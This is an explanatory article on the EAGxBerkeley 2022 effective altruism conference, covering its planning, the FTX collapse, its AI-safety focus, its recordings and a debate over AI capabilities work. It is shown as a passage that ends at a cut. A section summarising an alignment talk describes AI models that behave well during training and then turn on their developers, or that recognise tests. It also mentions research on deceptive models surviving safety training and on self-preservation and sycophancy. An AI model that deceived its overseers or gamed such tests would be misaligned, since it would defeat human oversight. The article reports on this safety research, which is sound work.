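# EAGxBerkeley 2022: its talks, its recordings and its AI safety programme

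## The conference and the collapse of FTX three weeks earlier

EAGxBerkeley 2022 was a three-day conference on effective altruism held in Oakland, California, from 2 to 4 December 2022. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Its members work on and donate to a fairly small number of causes, including global poverty, farmed animals, pandemics and AI safety, which means work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. AI safety made up a large share of the programme. Three weeks before the conference, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had become one of the movement's biggest donors, filed for bankruptcy.

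EAGx conferences are regional events supported by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which also runs a series of large conferences called EA Global. *Upcoming EA conferences in 2023 (and 2022)* (Nathan and Rodriguez, 2022), written on CEA's behalf, explains how the two differ. CEA's staff run EA Global and set a high bar for admission, expecting attendees to know EA well and already be acting on it, for example through full-time work or study. Local organisers run EAGx conferences with money and mentoring from CEA. They handle admissions themselves and aim at newer people who live in the region.

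Elika Somani, Mat Allen and Tzu Kit Chan, who was then a college student, formed a team in June 2022 and organised the conference. Most of the information now available about it comes from their long and unusually frank EAGxBerkeley retrospective. They were not fully independent of CEA. For instance, they trained for admissions with Ollie Base of CEA and sent him the applications they were unsure about.

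In her call for applications, Elika Somani wrote that the conference was not an EA Global. She wanted students and young professionals in North America, plus more experienced people who lived nearby.

EAGxBerkeley 2022 was held in downtown Oakland, at the convention centre attached to the Marriott hotel. The organisers needed a venue for 500 to 1,000 people, and the San Francisco Bay Area has surprisingly few, so this was their only candidate. It had one free weekend left in 2022, and they didn't want to wait for 2023 because CEA had booked the same building for an EA Global that February. The weekend fell during final exams, and Chan wrote afterwards that he wished more college students had come.

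About 900 people applied and 600 registered. The organisers estimate that between 550 and 600 attended. There were 110 sessions and around 50 speakers. The retrospective gives an "acceptance rate of 67%", which is 600 divided by 900. Accepted applicants don't always register, so the real rate was probably higher. The average age of respondents to the feedback survey was 25.6, but only about a third of attendees filled it in.

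### FTX and the Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried started the trading firm Alameda Research in November 2017 and the exchange FTX in May 2019, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of FTX collapse*. FTX held its customers' money and let them trade with it, while Alameda traded on its own account. The two were supposed to be separate businesses, and the later criminal case was about that separation.

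Bankman-Fried's link to EA dated from his junior year at MIT, when he met William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher and one of the movement's founders (Tiku, 2022, *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny*, The Washington Post). EA at the time encouraged some of its members to "earn to give", or take a very well-paid job to donate the income, and Bankman-Fried became the best-known example. He also sat on CEA's board until 2019. He said he had founded FTX to give away 99% of what it earned him, and according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), he planned to donate up to $1 billion by the end of 2022. The article was published on 17 October, at about the time the organisers in Oakland were settling their list of speakers.

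People in the movement had begun to plan around this money. In May 2022 MacAskill published a post on the state of EA funding that named the success of FTX as the main piece of news, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). He put Bankman-Fried's net worth at an estimated $24 billion and said Bankman-Fried meant to give away essentially all of it, but added that crypto assets are volatile and hard to value.

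Much of the giving went through the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker for projects meant to protect humanity's long-term future. Bankman-Fried and other FTX executives funded it, as Blockworks' *Ineffective Altruist* explains. AI was one of the fund's declared priorities. In September 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its staff's minds about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The fund put more than $130 million into EA projects in 2022, a large sum for a movement of this size but a small part of what Bankman-Fried had promised. When FTX collapsed, current grantees lost money they were counting on, and the much larger sums that people expected in later years disappeared.

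### From 2 November to 2 December

FTX went from apparent health to bankruptcy in nine days. On 2 November the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet. A large part of Alameda's assets consisted of FTT, a token that its sister company FTX had created and could issue at will, so Alameda's solvency depended on the token's price. Binance, a rival exchange that had invested $100 million in FTX in 2019, still held a large amount of FTT, and on 6 November its chief executive announced that Binance would sell it.

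The token's price fell and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX could not repay them all because billions of dollars of their deposits had gone to Alameda. It stopped withdrawals on 8 November. Binance agreed that day to buy the company, subject to a review of its books, but backed out the next day. On 10 November the Future Fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Grantees who had already been paid did not know whether the bankruptcy estate would ask for the money back.

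Bankman-Fried gave a live interview at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 30 November, two days before the conference opened. He presented FTX's failure as the result of mistakes caused by his ignorance of accounting and risk. The EA Forum post *SBF's recent live interview at the DealBook Summit* noted that parts of this story seemed to contradict the evidence that FTX and Alameda had mixed their funds. Bankman-Fried occasionally mentioned donations but did not otherwise bring up effective altruism. Also on 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought large language models to a mass public.

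| Date in 2022 | The conference | Outside events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | The three organisers form a team | |
| Mid-October | Speakers settled; applications open | |
| About 1 November | Programme finished | |
| 2 November | | CoinDesk publishes Alameda's balance sheet |
| 8 November | | FTX stops withdrawals |
| 10 November | | Future Fund staff resign |
| 11 November | | FTX files for bankruptcy |
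| 20 November | Applications close | |
| 30 November | Admissions finished at about this time | ChatGPT released; Bankman-Fried speaks at DealBook |
| 2 December | Conference opens | |
| 4 December | Conference closes | |
| 12 December | | Police in the Bahamas arrest Bankman-Fried |

The order of these dates matters for anyone reading the programme today. The organisers had their speakers two weeks before the first public sign of trouble at FTX, and they finished the schedule about a day before it. ChatGPT was still a month away. The weight they gave to AI safety therefore can't have been a reaction to either event. (Speakers could of course still change what they said on the day.)

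Applications to attend stayed open for nine days after FTX's bankruptcy, so some attendees presumably applied knowing about it. The organisers were still admitting people at the end of November. A member of CEA's events team recalled in a comment on the forum post *Proposed improvements to EAG(x) admissions process* that the event had "a lot of late applications".

The turnout is not a reliable measure of how the scandal affected interest in EA. The same CEA staff member wrote that the conference had an unusually hard cap, because the organisers had to cut the catering budget drastically from their first proposal, and that it had to turn people away. The six hundred registrations may therefore reflect how many meals the budget covered. There is no evidence that FTX caused the cut. The staff member gave no reason for it, and the retrospective says only that catering at the venue was very expensive.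 He also thought the no-show rate was possibly higher than usual, which could be due to FTX, exams or chance.

Bankman-Fried had not been arrested or charged when the conference met. He was arrested later that month, accused of defrauding his customers (New Statesman, 2023). A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and in 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026).

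The appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026. He had argued that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and would eventually have repaid everyone. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the court's answer that the fraud was complete as soon as he moved customers' money to Alameda, however firmly he believed he could return it. He applied for a presidential pardon in the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September 2026 he took the case to the Supreme Court, where he is also challenging an order to forfeit $11 billion. Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026) summarises the petition from CNN's reporting.

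People in Oakland had none of this information. They knew that the money was gone and that there were strong suspicions about how. CEA wrote in similar terms in its review of the year, citing "suspected illegal and/or immoral behaviour of FTX executives" and a "significant hit" to the community. One EA Forum user, in *2022 was a year of continued growth for CEA and our programs*, called that very understated.

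### How the organisers handled it

The organisers wrote very little about FTX. The 27-page retrospective covers logistics in some detail, including T-shirt sizes and catering, but mentions FTX in only two bullet points. Both are in Chan's personal notes at the end, and both break off mid-sentence.

Chan writes that CEA's Community Health team, which deals with wellbeing and misconduct in the movement, advised the organisers to consider having "FTX-related conversation spots". His sentence breaks off after the word "to", before giving the purpose. He does not say what form the spots would take or whether the organisers followed the advice.

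The second is about the press. Chan writes that "handling the FTX situation" meant "unwanted media attention / journalists". Beneath this is an unfinished line that begins "on the flip side", names Kelsey Piper, and ends at "and". Piper, then a journalist at Vox, had published a much-discussed exchange of messages with Bankman-Fried in mid-November, which may be why she is named. The wording suggests that Chan counted whatever she did as a good thing, but it is unclear from the line what she did or whether she was at the conference.

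Somani and Allen don't mention FTX in their notes. Elsewhere in the retrospective, one of Somani's co-organisers wrote that being at the event was "pleasantly boring" and that there were "no big fires", and gave much of the credit to her insistence on finishing everything early. The remark is about logistics and doesn't show how the several hundred people there felt, but it does suggest that the journalists did not disrupt the running of the event.

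Reporters had reason to be interested. Tiku's article of 17 November had described a movement at a crossroads and examined its closeness to Bankman-Fried. For *Is Effective Altruism Now Defective?*, in New York magazine, Van Zuylen-Wood (2022) sat in a bar with members of the city's EA group, whose director wondered what part the movement had played in the collapse and whether it would now be harmed in turn. The issue was on sale during the conference, but the article is about New York. No article reported from the floor in Oakland has come to light, so Chan's line about journalists is uncorroborated. Chan doesn't say how many reporters came, which outlets they worked for or what they asked.

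Attendees' accounts are not much more detailed. Venkatesh, who had known EA only through online courses and the forum, came on a travel grant and wrote that this was his first time in a room full of effective altruists. Of the four goals he had set himself, three went much better than he expected and one went less well. He called the experience "net positive" overall.

The survey comments that the organisers selected are about cancelled one-on-one meetings, the lack of snacks, rationality workshops, elitism, and whether there was too much AI. None of them mentions FTX. This is weak evidence that it was not on people's minds, since the organisers describe part of the selection as non-exhaustive and two-thirds of attendees did not answer the survey. The published questions also gave people little prompting to mention FTX, since they did not ask about it. They did ask about the food, the conference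 app and an "Anything but EA" hour, in which attendees were meant to stop networking and play games.

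## How the organisers built a programme centred on AI safety

Somani took charge of the speakers and the timetable. The EAGxBerkeley retrospective includes her eight-step account of the process, and the order of the steps partly explains why AI safety took up so much of the conference.

She began with a long list of possible speakers and gave priority to people who lived nearby. The team then decided which themes it definitely wanted and how well they suited the likely attendees. Her example of a theme is cause prioritisation, the EA term for comparing problems to decide which deserve the most effort. She shared the list with Ollie Base and the Community Health team at CEA, who were asked to review it and suggest additions. Then she invited a few people working on each cause and kept inviting more until enough had accepted.

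Many speakers already had a title and slides. Somani helped the others settle on a topic, and she asked people in relevant fields to join career panels. She planned the timetable in a spreadsheet of every room at every hour. She first placed the speakers who had asked for particular times, then filled the remaining slots, trying not to schedule talks on the same cause at the same time. She then sent the draft to the speakers and made the changes they needed.

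The rule against clashes helps people who want to hear every talk on one subject. It also spreads the biggest subject over the most hours, because each talk on a subject needs its own time slot. Someone with no interest in AI may therefore have seen an AI session on offer for much of the weekend, even with alternatives in other rooms. The rule failed at least once, as an attendee complained that two entrepreneurship talks, listed as "CE & Momentum", were on at the same time.

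Somani later regretted doing so much of the planning alone. She had written most of the strategy documents, so key parts of the conference were more hers than the team's, which caused some conflict. Her comments were about strategy in general, and there is no sign that her co-organisers disagreed with her about AI.

### Why AI safety

The organisers emphasised AI safety because of the conference's location. The Bay Area has many AI safety organisations, so many potential speakers were nearby, and the conference was attracting many applicants interested in the subject. The organisers wrote in their retrospective that it therefore "made sense to have a pretty strong AI safety focus". They included workshops on rationality for similar reasons, as many people from the rationalist community, which tries to improve how people reason and make decisions, also live in the area.

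The first reason is mostly practical. A local speaker needs no flight and often no hotel room, and Somani thought the conference had more speakers than average mainly because so many of them were local. But by starting from a list of nearby people, she had partly settled the themes before the team discussed them, since a similar list in a city full of global health charities would have led to different themes.

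The dates complicate the second reason. Somani had nearly all her speakers by the time applications opened, so she must have relied on what she expected applicants to be interested in. A save-the-date form with more than 500 names may have helped, although it is unclear whether it asked about interests. She could have seen some applications by the time she finished the timetable. Her expectation seems to have been right, since the organisers' summary of the survey comments mentions "lots of AI interest".

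FTX's collapse and the release of ChatGPT both came too late to explain the programme's emphasis on AI safety. FTX's Future Fund may have supported some of the people on Somani's list, but nothing in the organisers' account connects the fund to the choice of speakers.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) does not appear to have asked for the emphasis on AI safety either. Its staff choose the content for EA Global, according to *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, but the local team chose it for EAGxBerkeley. CEA's general policy, set out in *Moderation and Content*, is to create spaces for careful thought without taking an official position on which cause is best. CEA acknowledges there that it "can't be quite so neutral" when it has to divide up content. Base and the Community Health team saw the Berkeley speaker list and could have commented on the balance, but the organisers don't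 say whether they did.

### Whether the emphasis fed on itself

Planning a conference around attendees' interests is reasonable. People had only a weekend, and a student who hopes to work on AI safety gets more from meeting ten people in the field than from meeting two. But this event was for newcomers, which makes the approach harder to justify.

The organisers announced the date on 5 August in the save-the-date post *EAGxBerkeley* (ES, tzukitchan and TheMatAllen, 2022). They sought people with "roughly 20-50 hours of engagement" with EA, among others. People this new to EA may not have a settled view about which problem matters most. If most of the experts they meet work on AI, they could easily mistake evidence about who lives near Oakland for evidence about what is important. Some of them will then go into AI safety, and the next organiser to list nearby speakers will find even more who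 work on it.

The August post did not mention AI. It promised details of speakers and content in the following months, so the earliest sign-ups cannot have been a response to an AI-heavy programme. This counts against the strongest version of the worry, that the programme attracted the applicants who were then used to justify it. But a vague announcement may put off people who work on other causes. A commenter on the forum post *Consider publishing EAG/x program earlier* wrote that animal advocates often can't tell whether one of these conferences is worth their time, because they can't see the talks or the attendees beforehand.

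How much a weekend like this changes anyone is uncertain. The EA Forum's *EAGx* topic page lists a case-control survey, posted by the user Fods12 in July 2024, that found no behavioural or attitudinal changes in EAGx attendees after six months. If that was also true in Oakland, the programme can't have pushed many people towards AI, and the conference did little of what its organisers hoped for. However, six months is a short time in which to see a student's career change direction.

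The organisers chose to centre the 2022 programme on AI safety, which even a Bay Area conference did not have to do. When EAGxBerkeley returned in September 2024, the announcement *Only two weeks left to apply to EAGxBerkeley 2024* promised talks and workshops in "a diverse range of cause areas". Its examples included talks on cash transfers in Kenya, farmed animals and technical approaches to AI misalignment. These examples don't show how the sessions were divided among causes, but the later organisers evidently thought variety was worth advertising.

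### The rest of the programme

The 110 sessions included panels, meetups, office hours and "speed friending", in which people have a series of short conversations with strangers, as well as talks. The organisers counted 40 to 50 "speakers" (the quotation marks are theirs), of whom about 10 to 20 were locals who held office hours or sat on panels. The other 20 to 40 presumably gave a talk or ran a workshop, some of them more than once.

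There is no reliable figure for the share of sessions that were about AI. Attendees could see the schedule in Swapcard, the conference app, but the organisers keep their planning documents private because some contain speakers' contact details. A count of sessions would also leave out the one-to-one meetings, which Somani described as the most important part of these conferences. Survey respondents averaged 9.5 each. If all 550 or more attendees had that many, there were over 2,500 meetings. The true number is probably lower, because people who answer surveys tend to be keener, but it would still be far more than 110.

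The organisers deliberately made one other strand large, the rationality workshops. They wrote that attendees enjoyed these workshops very much and advised future organisers to run several, repeating topics if necessary. Career-planning sessions included panels by field and a workshop from 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice. Another workshop covered theories of change, which are step-by-step accounts of how a project is supposed to achieve its goal. Attendees could also give short "lightning talks".

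Office hours let anyone sit down with a speaker without arranging a meeting first. Some respondents counted these conversations among their most valuable experiences. However, Swapcard did not block out speakers' office hours, so other attendees could book meetings with speakers at those times, and a few speakers missed their own sessions.

Thirty-one organisations had places at the career fair. Some attendees learned about jobs and met recruiters there, while others found unstaffed booths. Although there were many local speakers, one respondent thought there were too many students for the number of professionals. Another, who evidently had some experience, spent a lot of time on requests for advice from very junior students and often couldn't answer their questions.

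Software engineers met during the conference and planned a hackathon for the following Monday, 5 December. The hackathon's organisers expected 25 to 30 people and 45 came, according to *Lessons learned from EA hackathon following EAGxBerkeley*. In seven hours, with bad wifi, the participants built a calculator for people deciding how much to donate, contributed to open-source software and updated the website of a project called Impact Markets. None of the listed results was about AI safety. Only eight people filled in the feedback survey, and they rated the hackathon 4.1 out of 5 overall.

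The "Anything but EA" hour ran on Saturday and Sunday. The organisers scheduled no educational sessions during it and blocked one-to-one bookings in the app. They offered games, meditation and art. Respondents rated the hour 7.3 out of 10. One said that a game of tag on Saturday might have been the most valuable part of the conference. Another had come for career conversations and resented losing an hour of them. A third felt that telling people not to talk about EA wasn't enough of a plan, and wanted the hour to have a set location.

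### What attendees thought

About 34% of attendees answered the survey, or roughly 190 to 200 people. EAGxBerkeley's organisers published these averages:

| Survey question | Average |
| --- | --- |
| Likelihood of recommending EAGx to someone with similar interests | 8.5 out of 10 |
| One-to-one meetings | 9.5 |
| New connections | 8.1 |
| "EAGx is a place where I feel welcome" | 4.4 out of 5 |
| EAGx keeps me motivated to do good | 4.4 out of 5 |
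| Others are open to ideas different from their own | 4.1 out of 5 |
| People express their beliefs with humility | 3.8 out of 5 |

These scores are good, with humility the lowest of the four marked out of five. They don't show whether the programme had too much AI in it. The organisers did not break the answers down by cause, so we can't tell whether people who worked on animals or global health felt less welcome than people who worked on AI. The recommendation question was about friends or colleagues with interests similar to the respondent's own, so if most respondents were interested in AI safety, the average could be high even if a minority with other interests had a poor weekend. Several questions were also about "EAGx" in general, and some respondents had been to other conferences in the series, so their answers may partly reflect those events.

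The respondents were also not all newcomers. Before the conference, they knew an average of 15.4 people in the EA community well enough to ask for a favour, or 10 without the outliers. Someone with ten such contacts is likely to find a conference like this easier than someone with none. The survey also included a question about the percentage of interactions that respondents found valuable. The answer might have been the most useful figure, but the organisers left it blank.

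The written comments contain more about AI, though the organisers summarised many of them and did not count them. Some people thought the event focused too much on AI safety. They wanted more interaction, and a way to tell who was mainly interested in AI safety and who had come for another cause. Others said the most valuable part of the conference was talking with AI safety and governance researchers and getting career and research advice. Both reactions would make sense if the organisers had served their largest group well but left some of the others searching for each other. Better labels in the app might have helped, and another respondent asked to be able to search for people by keyword or tag.

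Outside AI, one respondent valued learning about the Good Food Institute's efforts to move people away from meat production. Another praised the variety of the talks and how well they suited beginners.

The most serious complaint involving AI came from a respondent who had met attendees who thought community health was unimportant. These attendees argued that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do, would arrive so soon that everyone ought to "sprint to find solutions" and could ignore work on diversity and inclusion. This is one person's account of an unknown number of conversations, and the attendees might have put their argument more carefully.

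As reported, though, the argument is weak even for someone who accepts the short timeline. A deadline is a reason to drop work that doesn't help to meet it. But a field trying to grow quickly needs newcomers to stay and colleagues to trust each other, and misconduct or contempt can drive both groups away within months. A better argument would be that a particular diversity project takes more time than it is worth, which would need evidence about that project.

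One comment suggested that the events could do more to highlight disagreements within the community. This change would have been easy to make. A debate about how soon advanced AI will arrive, or whether it deserves priority over other causes, would still have counted as AI content. It would also have shown people with 20 to 50 hours of engagement with EA that the experts on stage disagreed.

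## Who spoke, and how to trace the recorded talks

No public list of the conference's 40 to 50 speakers has been found. *EAGxBerkeley 2022 Retrospective*, the shorter version of the organisers' report posted on the EA Forum, includes no speakers' names. The long version contains a few names, mostly in survey answers. Those answers and one attendee's account of the weekend mention four possible speakers, only two of whom clearly ran a session.

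Respondents' most valuable experiences included "Michael Air's Theory of Change workshop". The name is almost certainly a misspelling of Michael Aird, who worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. *EAG Talks*, Aaron Bergman's podcast feed of conference recordings, lists Aird as a speaker at EAGxAustralia in the same year.

Respondents also praised "Duncan's rationality workshops!" without giving a surname. The most likely candidate is Duncan Sabien, who was curriculum director at the Center for Applied Rationality in Berkeley. In *Center for Applied Rationality Workshop (2018)*, Sabien (2018) taught an EA Global audience in San Francisco techniques such as managing one's "personal autopilot". Nothing confirms that he was in Oakland that weekend, though.

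The evidence that Bruce Friedrich of the Good Food Institute spoke is weaker. One respondent learned about his and the institute's work, but that could have been at a talk, at the career fair or over lunch. An attendee who wrote about the conference online met people from an organisation that wanted government money for plant-based meat research. That sounds like the Good Food Institute, so its staff may have attended, with or without Friedrich.

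The same attendee jokingly asked Kelsey Piper whether she does a lot of crime, and she said no. Piper was therefore at the conference, which Chan's unfinished note about her had left unclear, but there is no record of her giving a talk.

No speakers on AI safety or governance, the programme's main emphasis, have been identified. The survey respondents who valued talking to researchers in these fields didn't name them. No recording of an AI talk from the conference has been found either, though someone may well have uploaded one.

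### Filming for under $650

The convention centre had an in-house audio-visual team, but filming cost extra. The organisers received a quote of $20,000 for the equipment and labour to film in one room. Filming in all the rooms would have cost $60,000, which they considered "nowhere near worth it". They instead made their own arrangement, which they describe as "a <$650 solution to record in each room".

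That could mean $650 per room or $650 altogether. Either way the saving is large, since even ten rooms at $650 each would have cost $6,500, about a third of the quote for a single room. But the cheaper option left the organisers with more work. Mat Allen coordinated the filming over Slack, but some tasks were missed, so he spent time on standby and had to set up equipment himself a couple of times. He thought paying one or two people who knew the equipment and had a fixed schedule would have been enough.

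One speaker complained that the video recording was set up late even though an organiser had confirmed it. Two of another speaker's three presentations began slightly late because the person responsible for the audio wasn't there. A third speaker's room manager was held up on Sunday morning, so the speaker set up the room alone. There were also complaints that some speakers were hard to hear, a problem one organiser had encountered at every conference they had worked at.

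Any surviving recordings are therefore likely to be patchy. Some may lack their opening minutes or have poor sound, and some talks may have no video at all. But there is clear evidence of only one late recording, which is not enough to conclude that most of the filming failed. Also, many of the 110 sessions were office hours, meetups and similar events, which nobody would normally film.

One survey respondent asked the organisers to record the conference, if necessary with "some other rudimentary means" such as Zoom. The respondent evidently hadn't noticed any cameras, perhaps because they were easy to miss or because the sessions he or she attended had none.

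### What CEA published

On 18 January 2023, a little over six weeks after the conference, CEA announced that recordings from seven 2022 conferences were on its YouTube channel. Three were EA Global conferences, in London, San Francisco and Washington, D.C. The others were EAGxBoston, EAGxOxford, EAGxBerlin and EAGxVirtual. EAGxBerkeley was not on the list, but CEA expected to add recordings from other conferences soon.

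EAGxBerkeley's absence in January means little, because EAGxRotterdam was missing too, and Nathan and Rodriguez give its dates as 4 to 6 November, a month before Berkeley. When someone asked about Rotterdam, they were told that the local team was still processing the videos and getting permission from speakers. CEA's announcement for the following year's conferences didn't name EAGxBerkeley either, but it mentioned many other talks from previous years, which could include a few from Oakland.

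A talk can also be filmed but never released, as CEA reviews footage and checks with speakers before publishing. After the 2023 announcement, a forum user proposed letting volunteers film the remaining talks on their phones. He guessed this would be worth the effort if five people watched at least 20 minutes of an average video. A CEA staff member replied that it would be a fair amount of work for a low-quality product that probably wouldn't get many views.

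The user had no viewing figures and said his estimate was rough. His case seems stronger for a conference like this one, where a bad recording might be the only record of what someone said. But if CEA applied the same standard to the Oakland footage, it may not have published all of it.

No episode in Bergman's podcast feed is labelled EAGxBerkeley. The feed includes only a selection of talks, and some are added very late. Several from EAGxAustralia 2022 appeared there only in November 2023. The only item with the 2022 event's name is on the *EAGxBerkeley 2024* event page. It is titled "EAGxBerkeley 2022 Higlights" (the organisers' spelling) and is presumably a short promotional video or a set of photographs.

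### Checking a candidate video

Four checks should settle most cases:

1. Read the event label in the title and description. It should have the "x", the full word "Berkeley" and the year 2022.
2. Find out when the speaker gave the talk. The upload date can be months later, so references to recent events are often more useful.
3. Look for the venue. Oakland rules out the EAGxBerkeley conferences of 2024 and 2026, but it doesn't rule out the EA Global held in the same building in February 2023.
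4. Find a second source, such as a schedule or the speaker's own page. The best would be the organisers' programme, which is private, but they invite people to request access.

A video with no label and no second source should stay unidentified, however well it seems to fit. For example, in early 2023 Chartable listed three episodes of the podcast EARadio: a workshop on theories of change for researchers, led by someone called Michael; a talk by Friedrich on government support for alternative proteins; and a conversation between Piper and the economist Tyler Cowen. All three came out in March or on 1 April, about when one might expect talks from Oakland, but none of their descriptions mentions a conference.

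But the podcast also released older recordings. In February it released an introduction to careers in AI safety by a speaker called Mrinank. This was Mrinank Sharma's EAGxBerlin talk, *How could you contribute to the development of safe AGI?* An episode from 3 April has the same description, word for word, as Habiba Islam's careers workshop at EA Global in San Francisco in 2022, which is listed in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast EA Talks*.

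The workshop on theories of change is the best of the three candidates because the subject and first name match a session held in Oakland. The match is not conclusive, since speakers often repeat a workshop at several conferences. Friedrich and Piper are weaker candidates because neither is known to have spoken at EAGxBerkeley.

### A worked example

Buck Shlegeris's talk "The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it" is easy to trace incorrectly. Shlegeris was then chief technology officer of Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that does alignment research, or technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. He was the kind of local AI speaker Somani was looking for, and he gave the talk in the building that hosted EAGxBerkeley.

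Bergman's label, "EAG Bay Area 23", points to EA Global. The feed's date for the episode, 26 May 2023, doesn't help identify the event because it is only the release date, and the venue doesn't help either. Happier Lives Institute's calendar entry, *EA Global*, puts the EA Global conference at the Oakland Marriott from 24 to 26 February 2023.

A second source is Shlegeris's own post, *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* (2023), which includes a transcript. He calls the event "EAG SF" there, though that label usually means the 2022 conference in San Francisco. In the transcript he mentions "Bing's new chatbot, which is named Sydney apparently". Microsoft released that chatbot in February 2023, so he can't have given this talk in San Francisco in 2022, or in Oakland that December.

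In the talk, Shlegeris asked what a company should do if it soon came close to building AI powerful enough to transform the world, and there had been no fundamental progress on alignment. The company expects someone else's AI to cause a catastrophe if it doesn't use its own, but its own AI may seize power if the company uses it as freely as possible.

He began with how developers already train chatbots. They first train a model to predict internet text, an efficient way to make it capable, and then train it further on answers that people rate. He saw two ways this could end in disaster. The raters may approve an answer because they lack information about its consequences that the model has. Or the model may behave well throughout training and act against its developers once it has real power. He called the second the King Lear problem, a name he took from the writer Holden Karnofsky. Lear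 has to judge his daughters before he gives them the kingdom, so the treacherous ones only need to flatter him until then.

Shlegeris proposed a simple remedy for each. Other AI systems can help the raters spot bad answers. To catch a treacherous model, developers can set up situations where it seems to have a chance to do something catastrophic, and watch what it does. In the story, Lear could have announced that he had handed over power, then waited a week before doing so. But this works only if the daughters believe him, and a more capable model may be better at recognising a test.

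He didn't claim that the plan was safe. He thought the raters would still miss some things, and wasn't sure whether they would miss enough to be fatal. He also said that models weren't yet smart enough to think of waiting for their chance, but "maybe soon". That remark was soon out of date. A year later, at the next Bay Area EA Global, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic presented his team's finding that models trained to deceive kept doing so after safety training. The team had trained in the deception on purpose, so the experiment tested whether it could be removed and didn't show that it arises by itself.

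Shlegeris later regretted the tone of his talk and wished he had presented the plan as something for dire circumstances. In the introduction to the transcript, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20% if companies followed such a plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, a risk he called "totally unacceptable". He still wanted developers to do at least as much as the plan proposed, because he expected many of them to do something riskier.

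A flawed plan may be better than standing aside if rivals will go ahead regardless, but the company no longer has that excuse if companies or governments can agree to slow down. Shlegeris had grown more hopeful about such an agreement since the talk, and suggested aiming for an overall risk of about 1%.

Bergman gives the same "EAG Bay Area 23" label to two other AI talks that could be mistaken for sessions from December. Beth Barnes described her team's work at the Alignment Research Center on testing advanced models for dangerous behaviour, and on standards that would make training or releasing a model depend on the results. Shlegeris says he changed his mind partly because of conversations with her, since plans like his probably wouldn't meet the standards she wanted.

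Ethan Perez of Anthropic spoke about using AI systems such as ChatGPT to uncover risks in other AI systems. His examples were power-seeking, self-preservation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). CEA also featured his talk in its announcement of recordings from 2023 conferences, which is a second source for the year.

### Conferences with similar names

EAGxBerlin is the label most similar to EAGxBerkeley. Happier Lives Institute's *Taking happiness seriously*, another calendar entry, dates EAGxBerlin to September 2022. "EAGxBerkeley" without a year isn't enough to identify the 2022 event, because there was also an EAGxBerkeley in 2016, at which Ajeya Cotra gave an introduction to effective altruism.

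| Conference | Dates | Venue or city | AI speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAGxBerlin 2022 | 16–18 September 2022 | Berlin | Mrinank Sharma |
| EA Global: Bay Area 2023 | 24–26 February 2023 | Oakland Marriott | Buck Shlegeris, Beth Barnes, Ethan Perez |
| EAGxBerkeley 2024 | 7–8 September 2024 | Lighthaven, Berkeley | Buck Shlegeris, Zac Hatfield-Dodds |
| EAGxBerkeley 2026 | 21–23 August 2026 | Lighthaven, Berkeley | |

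The 2024 conference is the easiest to confuse with this one, because only the year and venue differ. *EAGxBerkeley 2024* lists a session by Shlegeris, by then Redwood's chief executive, on the state of technical approaches to "catastrophic misalignment risk". It also lists one by Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic researcher, on the company's core views and Responsible Scaling Policy.

When the organisers of the 2026 conference opened applications, they hadn't settled the programme and were still asking for suggestions. Their code of conduct, in *EAGxBerkeley 2026*, prohibits recording other people without permission, so attendees' phone videos are unlikely to make up for missing official recordings.

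## The argument over whether attendees' AI work did harm

Some survey respondents thought the conference had too much AI in it. jimrandomh, a user of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, complained instead that some of the AI work he heard about made the world more dangerous. During the conference he posted that he had told three people in one day that their work or organisation seemed bad for the world, and that he expected to have had the same conversation 15 times by the end of the conference.

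The post is one critic's summary of private conversations, not a recorded session. He didn't name the people or their organisations, and he gave each side only a line or two. The people he spoke to might remember better answers than he reported. Three conversations can't show how common such work was among the 550 or more attendees.

By his account, none of the three disputed his premise that AI arriving very soon would be lethal, and they were arguing about what follows from it. If the premise is true, capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer) leaves less time for alignment research. Someone who rejects the premise has much less reason to worry about that.

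### Three conversations

At dinner, jimrandomh sat next to a new graduate who had just taken a job working on TensorFlow, Google's free software library for building neural networks. The graduate had no explanation for how the work could be good for the world and was open to doing something else. His group wasn't discussing safety, so jimrandomh suggested that he start those discussions.

This is the weakest of the three cases for harm. People use TensorFlow for many things that have nothing to do with advanced AI, and one junior engineer makes little difference to it. The graduate's lack of an answer suggests he hadn't thought much about the question, but it isn't evidence that his job was harmful.

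Another conversation was about optical interconnects, which use light to carry data between GPUs. Large AI models train on many of these chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging data, so faster links can speed up training. The people on this project planned to give their links to organisations whose AI research they considered safety research. jimrandomh replied that they would change their minds when they saw the money. He also thought that the organisations they named were really capabilities companies, and that a lack of computing power wasn't what held alignment research back.

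The prediction about money is a reasonable guess, since hardware is expensive to develop and the companies training the largest models would probably pay the most for it. A binding licence would be more reassuring than a stated intention. The point about computing power matters even if the developers keep their word. If a laboratory's safety researchers already have enough chips, faster links mostly benefit its other staff.

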